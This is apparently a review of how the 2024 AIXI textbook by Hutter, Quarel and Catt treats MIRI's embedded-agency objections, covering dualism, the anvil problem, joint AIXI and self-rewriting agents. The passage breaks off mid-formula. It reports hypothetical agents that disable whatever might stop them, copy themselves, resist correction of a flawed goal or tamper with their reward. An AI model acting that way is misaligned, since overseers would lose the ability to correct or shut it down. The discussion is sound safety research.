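# Embedded agency and safety in "An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence" (2024)

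## The textbook, the AIXI agent and the criticisms from MIRI

Universal artificial intelligence (UAI) is a mathematical theory of agents that learn to act well in unknown environments. Marcus Hutter founded it in 2000. It centers on AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but because it is completely defined, researchers can use it to prove theorems about how an extremely capable agent would behave.

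The best-known criticisms of AIXI come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. Their main complaint is that AIXI is a dualistic agent, one that stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it. A real machine is an embedded agent. It runs on hardware that is part of the world it reasons about, and things in that world can copy it, rewrite it or switch it off. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay by a specialist in AIXI theory who admits a possible bias in its favour, describes AIXI as a frequent negative example in agent foundations, the study of what a sound theory of agents would look like. This section considers how much of this criticism appears in the new textbook of UAI that Hutter and two younger colleagues published in 2024.

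### The book

Chapman & Hall/CRC published *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Marcus Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, in May 2024. At the time, Hutter and Catt worked at Google DeepMind, and Quarel was finishing a doctorate at the Australian National University. They wrote the book for late undergraduates and included a long background chapter on the probability, information theory and computability theory that such readers may lack. The publisher lists the book at 516 pages.

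Hutter's earlier monograph, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2004), is much denser. Its eight chapters run from sequence prediction through AIXI to computation and a closing discussion, and none has safety in its title. Hutter and colleagues call the new book a prequel and a sequel rather than a second edition, because it introduces the prerequisites more gently and covers two decades of later work. As a sequel, it ought to deal with the main objections of those decades, including MIRI's, but as an introduction for undergraduates it has limited room for unsolved problems.

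The book has six parts and sixteen chapters, which Hutter and colleagues arrange as follows.

| Part | What the chapters cover |
|---|---|
| I. Introduction | 1 Introduction; 2 Background |
| II. Algorithmic Prediction | 3 Predicting sequences by Bayesian methods; 4 Context tree weighting, an efficient prediction algorithm; 5 Variants of that algorithm |
| III. A Family of Universal Agents | 6 Agents and environments in general; 7 AIXI and the theory around it; 8 Senses in which such agents are optimal; 9 Alternatives to AIXI; 10 Several agents at once |
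| IV. Approximating Universal Agents | 11 AIXI limited to environments where only the latest observation and action matter; 12 An approximation that predicts by context tree weighting and plans by random sampling; 13 Computation |
| V. Alternative Approaches | 14 Feature Reinforcement Learning |
| VI. Safety and Discussion | 15 AGI Safety; 16 Philosophy of AI |

Any repair to the agent itself would most naturally appear in chapters 7 to 10, which cover AIXI, the senses in which it is optimal, its variants, and interactions between several agents. Limits on computation would belong in chapter 13. Chapter 15 is devoted to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, and chapter 16 covers philosophical questions. Neither the publisher nor Hutter's page gives section titles or page counts for chapters 15 and 16.

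Catt (2022) printed an adapted version of the opening chapter, taken from the book's draft, in his doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The draft's chapters were numbered slightly differently (feature reinforcement learning was chapter 15 and is chapter 14 in print), so its cross-references do not carry over directly. The draft chapter warns of a highly intelligent agent with a badly chosen goal that copies itself across the internet, disables whatever might stop it, and keeps its goal because changing it would count as a failure under the current one. It then proposes using AIXI as a model of how an AGI would act, and says the book will present several safety problems along with ways the theory helps to solve or avoid them. It also states outright that the UAI setup is dualist, which is the point MIRI criticizes.

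Hutter discussed similar topics in a keynote on superintelligence, which a forum user posted in transcript as *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*. He covered wireheading (where an agent gains high reward by tampering with the reward signal or its inputs), unsafe exploration, agents with short horizons and agents with an incentive to shut themselves down. He also said that his most recent book has a safety chapter. The talk is decent evidence of what he thinks is important, but only weak evidence of the book's contents.

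### Histories, policies and value

UAI models everything as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each time step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The observation and reward together form a percept, $e_t$. The history, $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$, is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$.

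A policy $\pi$ maps histories to actions, possibly with some randomness. An environment $\nu$ maps a history and an action to a probability for each possible next percept. Both may depend on the entire past. Much of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward) assumes that the current state contains everything relevant. UAI does not make this assumption, which is a large part of the case for calling it general.

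The designer expresses the task through the rewards. To get an agent to play chess, one gives a high reward for a win and a low one for a loss. How well a policy does in an environment from step $t$ onwards is its value, which Catt defines as

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

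The symbol $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu$ is the average over everything that might happen when policy $\pi$ runs in environment $\nu$. The discount factors $\gamma_k$ set how much a reward at step $k$ counts. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, and an agent that receives the full reward of 1 at every step has a value of exactly 1. If $\gamma_k = 0.9^k$, a reward 22 steps away counts about a tenth as much as a reward now. Discounting determines how far ahead the agent plans, and so how much it will give up now to learn something or gain some advantage later.

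### The AIXI equation

If the agent knew the true environment, it could simply pick the policy with the highest value there. AIXI does not know it, and uses a weighted sum over all candidates instead:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}), \qquad \xi = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu .$$

The class of candidate environments, $\mathcal{M}$, contains every environment that is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate its probabilities from below, without giving a bound on the error. The class includes semimeasures, in which the probabilities of a sequence's possible continuations may sum to less than the probability of the sequence itself. The missing probability is the chance that a program stops producing output.

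The Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, $K(\nu)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments get more weight, in line with Occam's razor. No candidate gets weight zero, in line with a rule Catt traces to Epicurus, that one should keep every theory that is consistent with the observations.

The sum $\xi$ is the universal mixture, which represents AIXI's beliefs. AIXI needs no learning mechanism beyond Bayes' rule. When a percept arrives, the rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment assigned to the percept, so environments that predicted badly lose weight relative to the others. Finally, $\arg\max_\pi$ selects the policy with the highest value under the mixture.

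Hutter's older way of writing the agent, with a fixed last step $m$ and no discounting, shows the planning more openly:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is a universal computer and $q$ a program of length $\ell(q)$ that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. The innermost sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The bracket is the total reward along that future. The alternating maxima and sums then work back to the present, taking the best action at each of the agent's turns and averaging over the percepts at each of the environment's turns. The formula is dualistic because the actions come from outside $q$, and no program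 in the sum computes the agent's choice.

### A choice between two buttons

In a toy example of the equation, an agent has two buttons and can press twice. It considers only two environments, A with a complexity of 2 bits and B with 4. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, which become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. The left button gives the same reward in both environments.

| Environment | Probability | Reward for left | Reward for right |
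|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When only one press remains, the agent presses left, because the left button gives a certain 0.5 and the right button is worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.44.

With two presses, the agent starts on the right instead of the left. Starting on the left earns 0.5 and teaches it nothing, because both environments give 0.5 for that press. Its best second press is then also worth 0.5, for a total of 1.00. Starting on the right has an expected reward of only 0.44, but it reveals which environment the agent is in. If the reward is 0.3, the agent is in A and presses left next for 0.5. If the reward is 1.0, it is in B and presses right again for another 1.0. The second press is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.60 on average, for a total of 1.04. The agent explores without being programmed to, because what it learns from the first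 press raises the expected reward of the second.

If B is slightly more complex, at 6 bits instead of 4, its probability falls to about 0.06. Starting on the right is then worth about 0.87 in total, compared with 1.00 for starting on the left, so the agent presses left twice. If B is the true environment, the agent misses half of the available reward and never gets evidence of its mistake.

That last case illustrates a limit of the theory. Ray Solomonoff proved a very strong guarantee for pure prediction, where the agent's choices have no effect on what comes next. If a computable source $\mu$ generates a binary sequence, the universal predictor's expected squared errors, summed over all time, are at most $K(\mu)\ln 2/2$. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, this bound is about 35. The guarantee requires the predictor to give positive prior probability to whatever generates the data, a condition known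 as a grain of truth.

An agent that acts has no such general guarantee, because it chooses which data it will see. Catt first says that AIXI eventually acts as well as the optimal agent in every environment of its class, but later reports Laurent Orseau's proof that AIXI cannot converge to optimal behaviour in all computable environments. The negative result is more important, because the positive theorem holds only if some single policy does well across the entire class. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI's remaining optimality properties depend heavily on the choice of prior.

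### What MIRI objected to

Most of MIRI's objections concern what the AIXI equation assumes, and they would still stand even if AIXI converged everywhere. Two texts contain the fullest lists. The first, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein's 2014 research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, names six problems, only some of which are criticisms of AIXI in the narrow sense.

- Realistic world-models: AIXI predicts a world on the far side of an input channel. An agent inside the world needs hypotheses about a world that contains it, and goals that concern this world and not just its own reward signal.
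- Decision theory: to choose well, an agent compares what would follow from each of its options. If the agent is a deterministic program, it will in fact take only one of them, and there is no agreed account of what "would follow" from the others.
- Logical uncertainty: standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of one. A machine with limited time also has to be unsure about mathematical facts, such as the output of a program it has not finished running.
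- Vingean reflection, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge: an agent that builds a smarter successor cannot predict the successor's individual actions, so it needs some more abstract reason to trust it. A result in logic, Löb's theorem, blocks the most obvious way of supplying one.
- Error tolerance: designers make mistakes, and an agent with a flawed goal usually has reason to resist correction. Soares and Fallenstein want designs that lack this incentive.
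- Value specification: nobody can write human values down as a formula. An agent has to learn them from data, and the data will fit many different sets of values.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote the second text, *Embedded Agency*, in 2018. They use AIXI as their example of a dualistic agent, ask what goes wrong when its assumptions fail, and sort the problems into four areas.

- Decision theory: an embedded agent has no clean input and output channels, so it has no ready-made function from actions to outcomes that it could maximize.
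- Embedded world-models: the agent is smaller than the world. An exact model of the world does not fit inside it, and the truth may not be among its hypotheses at all.
- Robust delegation: an agent that improves itself, or builds a successor, hands its goals to something more capable than it is, and has to do so without distorting them. Human designers of AI are in the same position.
- Subsystem alignment: an embedded agent consists of parts, and a part that is itself good at optimizing may work against the whole.

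The two lists overlap a good deal. Decision theory appears in both. The entry on embedded world-models covers realistic world-models and logical uncertainty, and the one on robust delegation covers Vingean reflection, error tolerance and much of value specification. Subsystem alignment is the only clear addition, so the ten entries describe about seven separate problems.

MIRI's criticisms relate to the AIXI equation in different ways. The world-models criticism is that $\mathcal{M}$, the class of candidate environments, cannot include AIXI itself. The decision theory criticism is that $\arg\max$ treats the action as a free variable. Logical uncertainty never arises for AIXI because the definition allows unlimited computation, and MIRI objects that this hides a problem every real machine will have. Value specification concerns $r$, which is supplied from outside as if the designer had already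 got it right. Vingean reflection and error tolerance concern changes to $\pi$, but the formalism includes no event in which the environment or the agent rewrites the policy. Subsystem alignment corresponds to no symbol in the equation, because $\pi$ is a single function without parts.

Hutter and his collaborators knew this literature years before the textbook appeared. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collects accessible references for the whole field, and its section on problems draws on published research agendas, including the 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The review covers the difficulty of making decisions when an agent is physically part of its world, and the paradoxes that arise when agents reason about their own reasoning. In 2016, Leike also wrote a paper on the grain of truth problem with Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, both of MIRI.

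We can't infer what the authors chose to teach from what they had read. In Catt's version of the opening chapter, the further reading on safety recommends the doctoral thesis of Tom Everitt, a student of Hutter's, and cites Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded measure of intelligence, but neither of the two MIRI texts. However, this is a draft of an introduction, and chapter 15 may well differ.

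### Five verdicts

A comparison between the book and the checklist can come out in five ways.

- Incorporated: the authors treat the criticism with its formal content, through a definition, a theorem or a worked model.
- Partly incorporated: they touch on it without that content, for example in a remark or a reference.
- Omitted: it is absent.
- Dismissed: they raise it and reject it, with a reason.
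- Unverified: the available sources do not settle the matter.

In a dispute between two schools, omission is easily confused with dismissal. A dismissal comes with a reason, which a critic can answer. An omission may reflect disagreement, but it may equally reflect lack of space, the level of the intended readers, or a judgement that the topic is not yet ready for a textbook. The 2018 review makes ignorance an unlikely explanation in Hutter's case, but the others remain possible. Omission is also harder to establish. One passage is enough to prove that a book covers a topic, but showing that it doesn't requires the full text or at least a detailed index.

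The book's chapter list, abstract and stated aims can be checked, as can the opening chapter in Catt's adaptation of the draft. The printed text of the chapters, including 15 and 16, was not available, so evidence of what a chapter contains has to come from a named reader who has the book. Papers and talks by the three authors show what they knew and thought, but not what they wrote in the book. Claims about a chapter's contents that no such reader has confirmed are marked "unverified", however likely they seem.

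## The assumption that the agent stands outside its environment

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates AIXI's dualism by comparing the agent to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and has no reason to suspect that the game is computing the player.

Critics often run together three claims about such an agent, and each needs its own support.

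- The world cannot alter AIXI's policy.
- AIXI is not among its own hypotheses.
- AIXI cannot learn that its body matters.

By definition, the world cannot alter the policy, because the value $V^\pi_\nu$ assumes that $\pi$ chooses the action at every future step, whatever the environment does. This restricts AIXI less than one might think. An anonymous AIXI specialist, in a reply to MIRI's side, gave roughly this example: from step 718 onwards, a fault makes a robot raise its right arm when AIXI chooses to raise the left. The faulty robot is another computable environment, so AIXI can learn about the fault from its observations.

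AIXI cannot represent an event that changes how its later actions are chosen. Commenters on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* discuss this problem for AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length ($l$) and running time ($t$). If engineers connected its output channel to its own source code, it might remain AIXItl for only one step, because its first action could overwrite the program. One commenter expected the replacement program to be useless, since the agent would start without a good model of what rewriting its code does.

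AIXI is not among its own hypotheses because it is too hard to compute. A program can approximate each environment in $\mathcal{M}$ from below, but choosing AIXI's action also requires comparing expected values under the whole mixture, which is harder. Even a version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is only computable in the limit, meaning that a program can revise its answer until it eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when that has happened. A world that contains a running AIXI is therefore not in $\mathcal{M}$, so its prior probability is zero and no evidence can raise it.

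Nobody will ever run the exact agent, but computable versions have a similar problem. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, considers a predictor that examines every program up to length $l$ and allows each one $t$ steps per turn. The predictor and any world that computes it need more than $t$ steps per turn, so the predictor assigns probability zero to its own existence. With $l = 20$ and $t = 1000$, there are about a million programs, so the predictor needs about a billion steps per turn but can only model worlds that take at most a thousand.

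The claim about the body matters most for safety. The claim is that AIXI would fail to protect the hardware it runs on, however much evidence it got. This doesn't follow from the other two claims. Hutter has pointed out in conversation that people long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. They were wrong about their own minds but still avoided physical dangers such as cliffs.

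### The anvil problem

The argument from dualism to self-destruction has five steps.

1. Every hypothesis in $\mathcal{M}$ takes actions as input and returns percepts.
2. So no hypothesis describes AIXI's choices as the output of a physical process in the world.
3. An agent can foresee what damage to its hardware would do only if it has a hypothesis of that kind.
4. So AIXI cannot foresee this, and will risk its hardware whenever the risk seems to pay.
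5. A machine built to approximate AIXI would inherit the defect.

The standard illustration is the anvil problem, named by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. In it, AIXI controls a robot that can lift an anvil above the computer running AIXI. Dropping the anvil would end the computation and any chance of further reward. The critics expect AIXI to drop it sooner or later to see what happens.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) defends this conclusion on behalf of Yudkowsky and himself, in a dialogue with a fictional supporter of AIXI. He attributes the failure to AIXI being "Cartesian", and he thinks unlimited computing power would not help.

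Both sides accept the first two steps. They disagree about whether foreseeing the damage requires a correct theory of what the agent is. The specialist who described the faulty robot thought that it doesn't. AIXI could believe that once the anvil lands, the camera shows black and the reward is zero forever. That hypothesis is computable, and an agent that believed it would leave the anvil alone. (Semimeasures, with their missing probability, give AIXI another way to represent an ending.)

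Bensinger answers that such a hypothesis would have too little weight. A program with a special rule for the anvil is longer than the same program without it, and nothing AIXI has seen so far favours the longer one. Suppose the rule adds 10 bits and these are the only two candidates. The longer program then has probability 1/1025. Suppose also that AIXI expects a value of 0.50 if it leaves the anvil alone. If it drops the anvil, it expects 0.51 if the ordinary program is right, because it would learn something from the crash, and 0 if the special rule is right. Dropping the anvil is then worth 0.51 × 1024/1025, or about 0.5095, so AIXI drops it. If the rule added only 5 bits, the longer program would have probability 1/33 and dropping the anvil would be worth about 0.495, so AIXI would leave it alone.

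The numbers are invented, but with them the dispute becomes a question about evidence. AIXI would get direct evidence of the danger too late to use it, so it would have to learn of the danger indirectly, and Bensinger's readers suggested several ways it might. One proposed putting several AIXItl agents in a room with cameras, mirrors and a connection to each other's inputs. If an anvil crushed one, the others would read garbage from it and might infer that the same could happen to them. Another reader objected that this would be only another percept for the survivors, whose own inputs would continue as before.

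A better suggestion was to run a single agent on several machines in different places. When it loses a machine, it can no longer see or act in that place, so the loss shows up in its own percepts and probably in its rewards. The agent never observes the loss of its last machine. But a rule that treats all the machines alike is simpler than one that makes an exception for the last, and AIXI favours simple rules.

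A third reader said that mistakes of this kind would have maimed or killed his children if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agreed that the key question is whether AIXI ever outgrows such mistakes. He wrote that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually arrived at one.

According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the matter with him, Hutter thinks AIXI would outgrow the anvil problem and that it will not matter in practice. An agent with a camera sees its own hand holding a pen, and AIXI would build a model of its hardware from such observations. The model might leave out only the part that produces and stores the actions, but that is the part the anvil would destroy.

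### Learning from harmless damage

Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, once argued with Hutter about this at length before they found that they had been using different definitions of AIXI. The AIXI equation determines what the agent does after any history that its own choices could have produced, but not after a history that includes an action it would not have chosen, for instance because an engineer's electrode overrode its choice.

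The obvious extension is for AIXI to accept the recorded actions and plan as well as it can from there. It then behaves like a player who takes over the controller from a clumsy friend, whose bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game.

Wyeth proposed an alternative in which AIXI ignores the recorded actions. It works out from the percepts alone what it would have chosen at each step,

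$$a^*_t = \pi^{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}),$$

and plans from that reconstructed history. Suppose AIXI chooses left, an electrode forces the arm to the right, and the camera shows the arm moving right. With the obvious extension, the history reads "right, and the arm moved right", which is no surprise. With Wyeth's version it reads "left, and the arm moved right". Environments in which a current through the electrode affects the arm now gain weight.

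Wyeth also proved a theorem about this agent. Let $f$ be the rule by which tampering turns the intended action into the one performed, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment that applies $f$ to each action before passing it on to $\mu$. Then

$$V^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu} = V^{\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}.$$

The left side describes Wyeth's agent, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, acting in $\mu$ while someone tampers with its actions. The right side describes ordinary AIXI, with no tampering, in a world where actions sometimes misfire. Both agents earn exactly the same reward. If $f$ is computable, AIXI can learn about the second world as it would about any other.

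Wyeth uses an informal argument to get from the theorem to the anvil problem. In it, engineers tamper with the hardware in small, harmless ways before they give the agent strong arms. The simplest explanation of what the agent then observes is a physical theory that covers its processor. The same theory predicts that a crushed processor means permanent interference, possibly with zero reward forever, so the agent avoids the anvil. The agent learns that damage to the hardware stops its choices from having their usual effects, but it never comes to believe that the choices themselves depend on the hardware.

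This is a good answer to the claim that AIXI cannot learn that its body matters, although it depends on careful engineers and on the right theory having a reasonable prior weight. Wyeth suggests that engineers could also design the robot's sensors to lower the reward when the robot is damaged, which would work like pain. His argument is weaker for real machines, which can only approximate AIXI. Such a machine might treat its earlier, cruder decisions as a kind of tampering and seek more computing power to reduce it, but Wyeth could not prove this. The forum's reference entry on the subject, Fox's *Anvil Problem*, now includes a note that a careful redefinition of this kind may patch the problem in practice.

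### Naturalized induction

Soares grants that, apart from a few quibbles, AIXI solves the problem Hutter set, which is to earn reward in an unknown environment on the other side of a channel. His main objection, which doesn't depend on the anvil problem, is that real machines face a different problem. He calls the predictive half of that problem naturalized induction, in which an agent has to work out from its sensory data what kind of universe contains and computes it.

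No one has stated this problem as precisely as Solomonoff stated his, and Soares identifies what is missing. The set of possible environments should include only worlds that contain the agent, but there is no agreed definition of when a program "contains" an algorithm. The set should also include our actual universe, whose physics may differ from what we now believe. Scoring the agent is also difficult, because it might build new sensors or make the world easier to predict, and because the world can change the agent's internal workings. Finally, a precise statement has to define what makes one possible reality simpler than another.

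Soares illustrates the gap with the Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, for a reward of 10, but working out how to do this requires a very long computation. A thermometer monitors the agent's temperature, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys everything inside and the reward is 0.

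A game might give 10 to an agent that chooses X on efficient hardware and 0 to an agent that chooses X on hardware that overheats. Hutter's framework, universal artificial intelligence (UAI), cannot express this game, because an environment in UAI receives only the action and so has to treat the two agents alike.

A commenter objected to this under the forum post that announced the report, So8res (2015), *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*, asking whether the agent could have sensors that measure its own heat, so that it receives the information as an observation. Sensors would help an agent that can choose to think less, but not AIXI, because nothing in its equation represents how long it thinks.

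In the paper version of *Embedded Agency* (2019), MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant also treat AIXI as an inspiration, because they feel they really understand how it works and would like to understand embedded agents equally well.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to bring AIXI's actions inside its hypotheses is to have it predict them. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. It uses one universal distribution for the whole history, actions and percepts together:

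$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t).$$

Each $\nu_i$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure with a positive weight $w_i$. It predicts what the agent does as well as what the agent sees, as a complete physical theory would. To plan, the agent needs to know which percept would follow each action, and it gets this by conditioning:

$$\xi^U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

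It then chooses the policy with the highest value under $\xi^U$, much as AIXI does under its own mixture.

Joint AIXI differs from ordinary AIXI mainly in treating its own actions as evidence about the world, as evidential decision theory does. For example, if two hypotheses have predicted every percept equally well, but one gave the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1, ordinary AIXI leaves their relative weights unchanged, while joint AIXI shifts them by a factor of nine in favor of the first.

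Wyeth and Hutter also show how dualism can be restored. Suppose each hypothesis pairs one policy with one environment and has weight $2^{-K(\pi)}2^{-K(\nu)}$. Policy and environment are then independent, so the agent's own actions give it no evidence about the environment. Its predictions of percepts match those of ordinary AIXI up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* a few months before the textbook appeared, makes the same independence assumption, but Joint AIXI does not.

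Researchers had generally assumed that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth (2025) wrote in announcing the paper that he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and had not found one. In *AIXI Agent foundations*, the series of posts that includes the announcement, he argues that researchers should turn the informal complaints about AIXI into theorems. He expects many of the faults to be repairable or never to arise in practice.

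Joint AIXI is still not among its own hypotheses, because its choices are harder to compute than any of those hypotheses. The usual guarantee for a predictor therefore doesn't apply, since it requires the truth to be among the predictor's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter assume nothing about where the actions come from and consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

Their test case has two actions, 0 and 1, and the environment returns the action as the reward, so $e_t = a_t$. The best policy always plays 1.

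Ordinary AIXI learns this environment whatever actions anyone takes. Suppose the copying rule has a prior weight of $2^{-10}$. The rule is always right, so the product of the probabilities that AIXI gives to the correct percepts never falls below $2^{-10}$. AIXI can therefore give the correct percept a probability of one half or less at most ten times.

Joint AIXI has no such protection. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that there is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it, and yet

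$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \xi_U(\omega_{2n}\mid\omega_{1:2n-1}) < 1.$$

The predictor's probability for the correct copy keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1, however many copies it has seen, although a human would spot the pattern within a few steps. If the probability keeps dropping to 0.9, the product of all the probabilities is below 0.00003 after a hundred drops and tends to zero. Wyeth and Hutter interpret the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts.

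One mixture dominates another if its probabilities are never smaller by more than some fixed factor, and most convergence proofs in this field depend on that property. The same example shows that $\xi^U$ does not dominate AIXI's mixture, because on the adversarial sequence AIXI's mixture stays above a positive constant while $\xi^U$ tends to zero. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate $\xi^U$ either. If they are right, neither agent is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the other in every case.

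Wyeth and Hutter get a positive result by normalizing $\xi_U$. Since $\xi_U$ is a semimeasure, its probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1, and normalizing divides each probability by their sum. For example, if $\xi_U$ gives the correct percept 0.80 and the wrong one 0.01, dividing by 0.81 gives about 0.99 and 0.01. They prove that the normalized probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment in the class, even if an adversary chooses the actions, as long as the percepts never stop.

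Together, the two theorems imply that unnormalized joint AIXI goes wrong in the copying environment because it keeps expecting that there may be no next percept, not because it comes to expect the wrong reward. Normalization could fix the predictions only if the probability of the wrong percept was already shrinking to zero.

The positive theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments with randomness. They also note, as a caveat to the negative theorem, that a working joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the adversarial sequence, which cannot be computable. If joint AIXI settled on playing 1 forever in the copying environment, its history would be an endless string of ones, which the universal distribution learns easily. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would settle on this, or whether it behaves well in reasonable environments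 generally.

Wyeth and Hutter have therefore not proved that joint AIXI fails as an agent, only that it lacks a guarantee ordinary AIXI has. Dualism provides that guarantee. Because AIXI doesn't try to explain its actions, no sequence of actions can mislead it about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to build a separate mixture for environments. Among the embedded alternatives, they favour reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are as powerful as the agent itself. They are less convinced by Orseau and Ring's model, in which the universe computes the agent, because its most extreme form assumes so little.

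### The split in the textbook

The sixth chapter of Hutter and colleagues' book, "Agency", is where they would most naturally introduce the division between agent and environment. The draft opening chapter already uses the critics' word, "dualist", but describing a model as dualist does not go as far as calling this a limitation and explaining the problems it causes.

Other sources add little. Hutter and colleagues' abstract and keywords for the book mention AGI safety and multiple agents, but not dualism or embedded agents. The forum post *New intro textbook on AIXI* criticizes AIXI because it "is not embedded", but the poster had seen only the table of contents and was objecting to the agent, not the book. Hutter's page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as embedded in an unknown environment, but "embedded" there means only that the agent interacts with the environment.

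The verdict is therefore unverified. If the draft's remark is in the published book, the criticism is at least partly incorporated. Whether the book also discusses the anvil problem or naturalized induction could not be checked. It cannot include the theorems on joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter published about a year later. In May 2024, critics had a strong informal case against dualism and some well-chosen examples, but no proof that could have gone into a textbook.

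## Agents that are computed by their environment

Wyeth, who has read the textbook, reports that it contains some work on embeddedness by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau. He recommends reading this work, although he views the subject differently and later set out his own approach in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025). His one-sentence remark about the book doesn't mention a chapter, but he most likely means a model that Orseau, one of Catt's doctoral supervisors, published with Mark Ring in 2012. Catt's version of the draft opening chapter cites this model and calls it a "physicalist" measure of intelligence, as opposed to a dualist one.

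*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) claims to give the first formal measure of intelligence for agents that are fully part of their environment. Orseau and Ring start from a dualistic agent and give the environment control first over the agent's code and then over its computation. They presented the measure at the 2012 AGI conference, where they won an award for the best idea, according to MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013).

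### From signals to a string of bits

The starting point is a measure by Shane Legg, who scored a policy by its expected total reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

$$V(\pi,h_{<t})=\sum_{a_t}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\sum_{o_t}\xi(o_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\big[r_t+V(\pi,h_{1:t})\big].$$

The formula adds the reward at this step to the value of everything afterwards, and averages the sum over the actions the policy might take and the observations that might follow. (Orseau and Ring treat the reward as part of the observation.) AIXI gets the highest value. The same $\pi$ appears on both sides of the equation, so nothing that happens can change the policy.

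Legg's measure doesn't account for the computing resources an agent uses. Stuart Russell had earlier proposed bounded optimality, where the goal is to find the best program that a given machine can run in real time. If the program hasn't produced an action when one is due, the machine takes a default action.

Orseau and Ring combine the two ideas and let the policy rewrite itself. At each step, the current policy $\pi_t$ outputs an action and the policy that will replace it, within a fixed number of computation steps and bits of memory:

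$$V(\pi_t,h_{<t})=\sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}}\pi_t(a_t,\pi_{t+1}\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\big[\gamma_t\,u(h_{1:t})+V(\pi_{t+1},h_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the environment, or a mixture of environments that represents the designers' beliefs. A utility function $u$ replaces the reward and gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The weights $\gamma_t$ sum to 1. The policy receives only the latest observation, so it can retain other information only by writing it into its successor's code. The environment cannot yet read or alter that code.

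Next comes what Orseau and Ring call space embedding, which moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent now only proposes its next policy, $\pi'_t$. The environment returns the policy that will actually run, $\pi_{t+1}$, which may be different. Since the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, including observations, there is no longer any need for separate channels for actions and observations. The history becomes a record of policies and proposals, $h_{1:t}=\pi_1\pi'_1\ldots\pi_t\pi'_t$, and the value becomes

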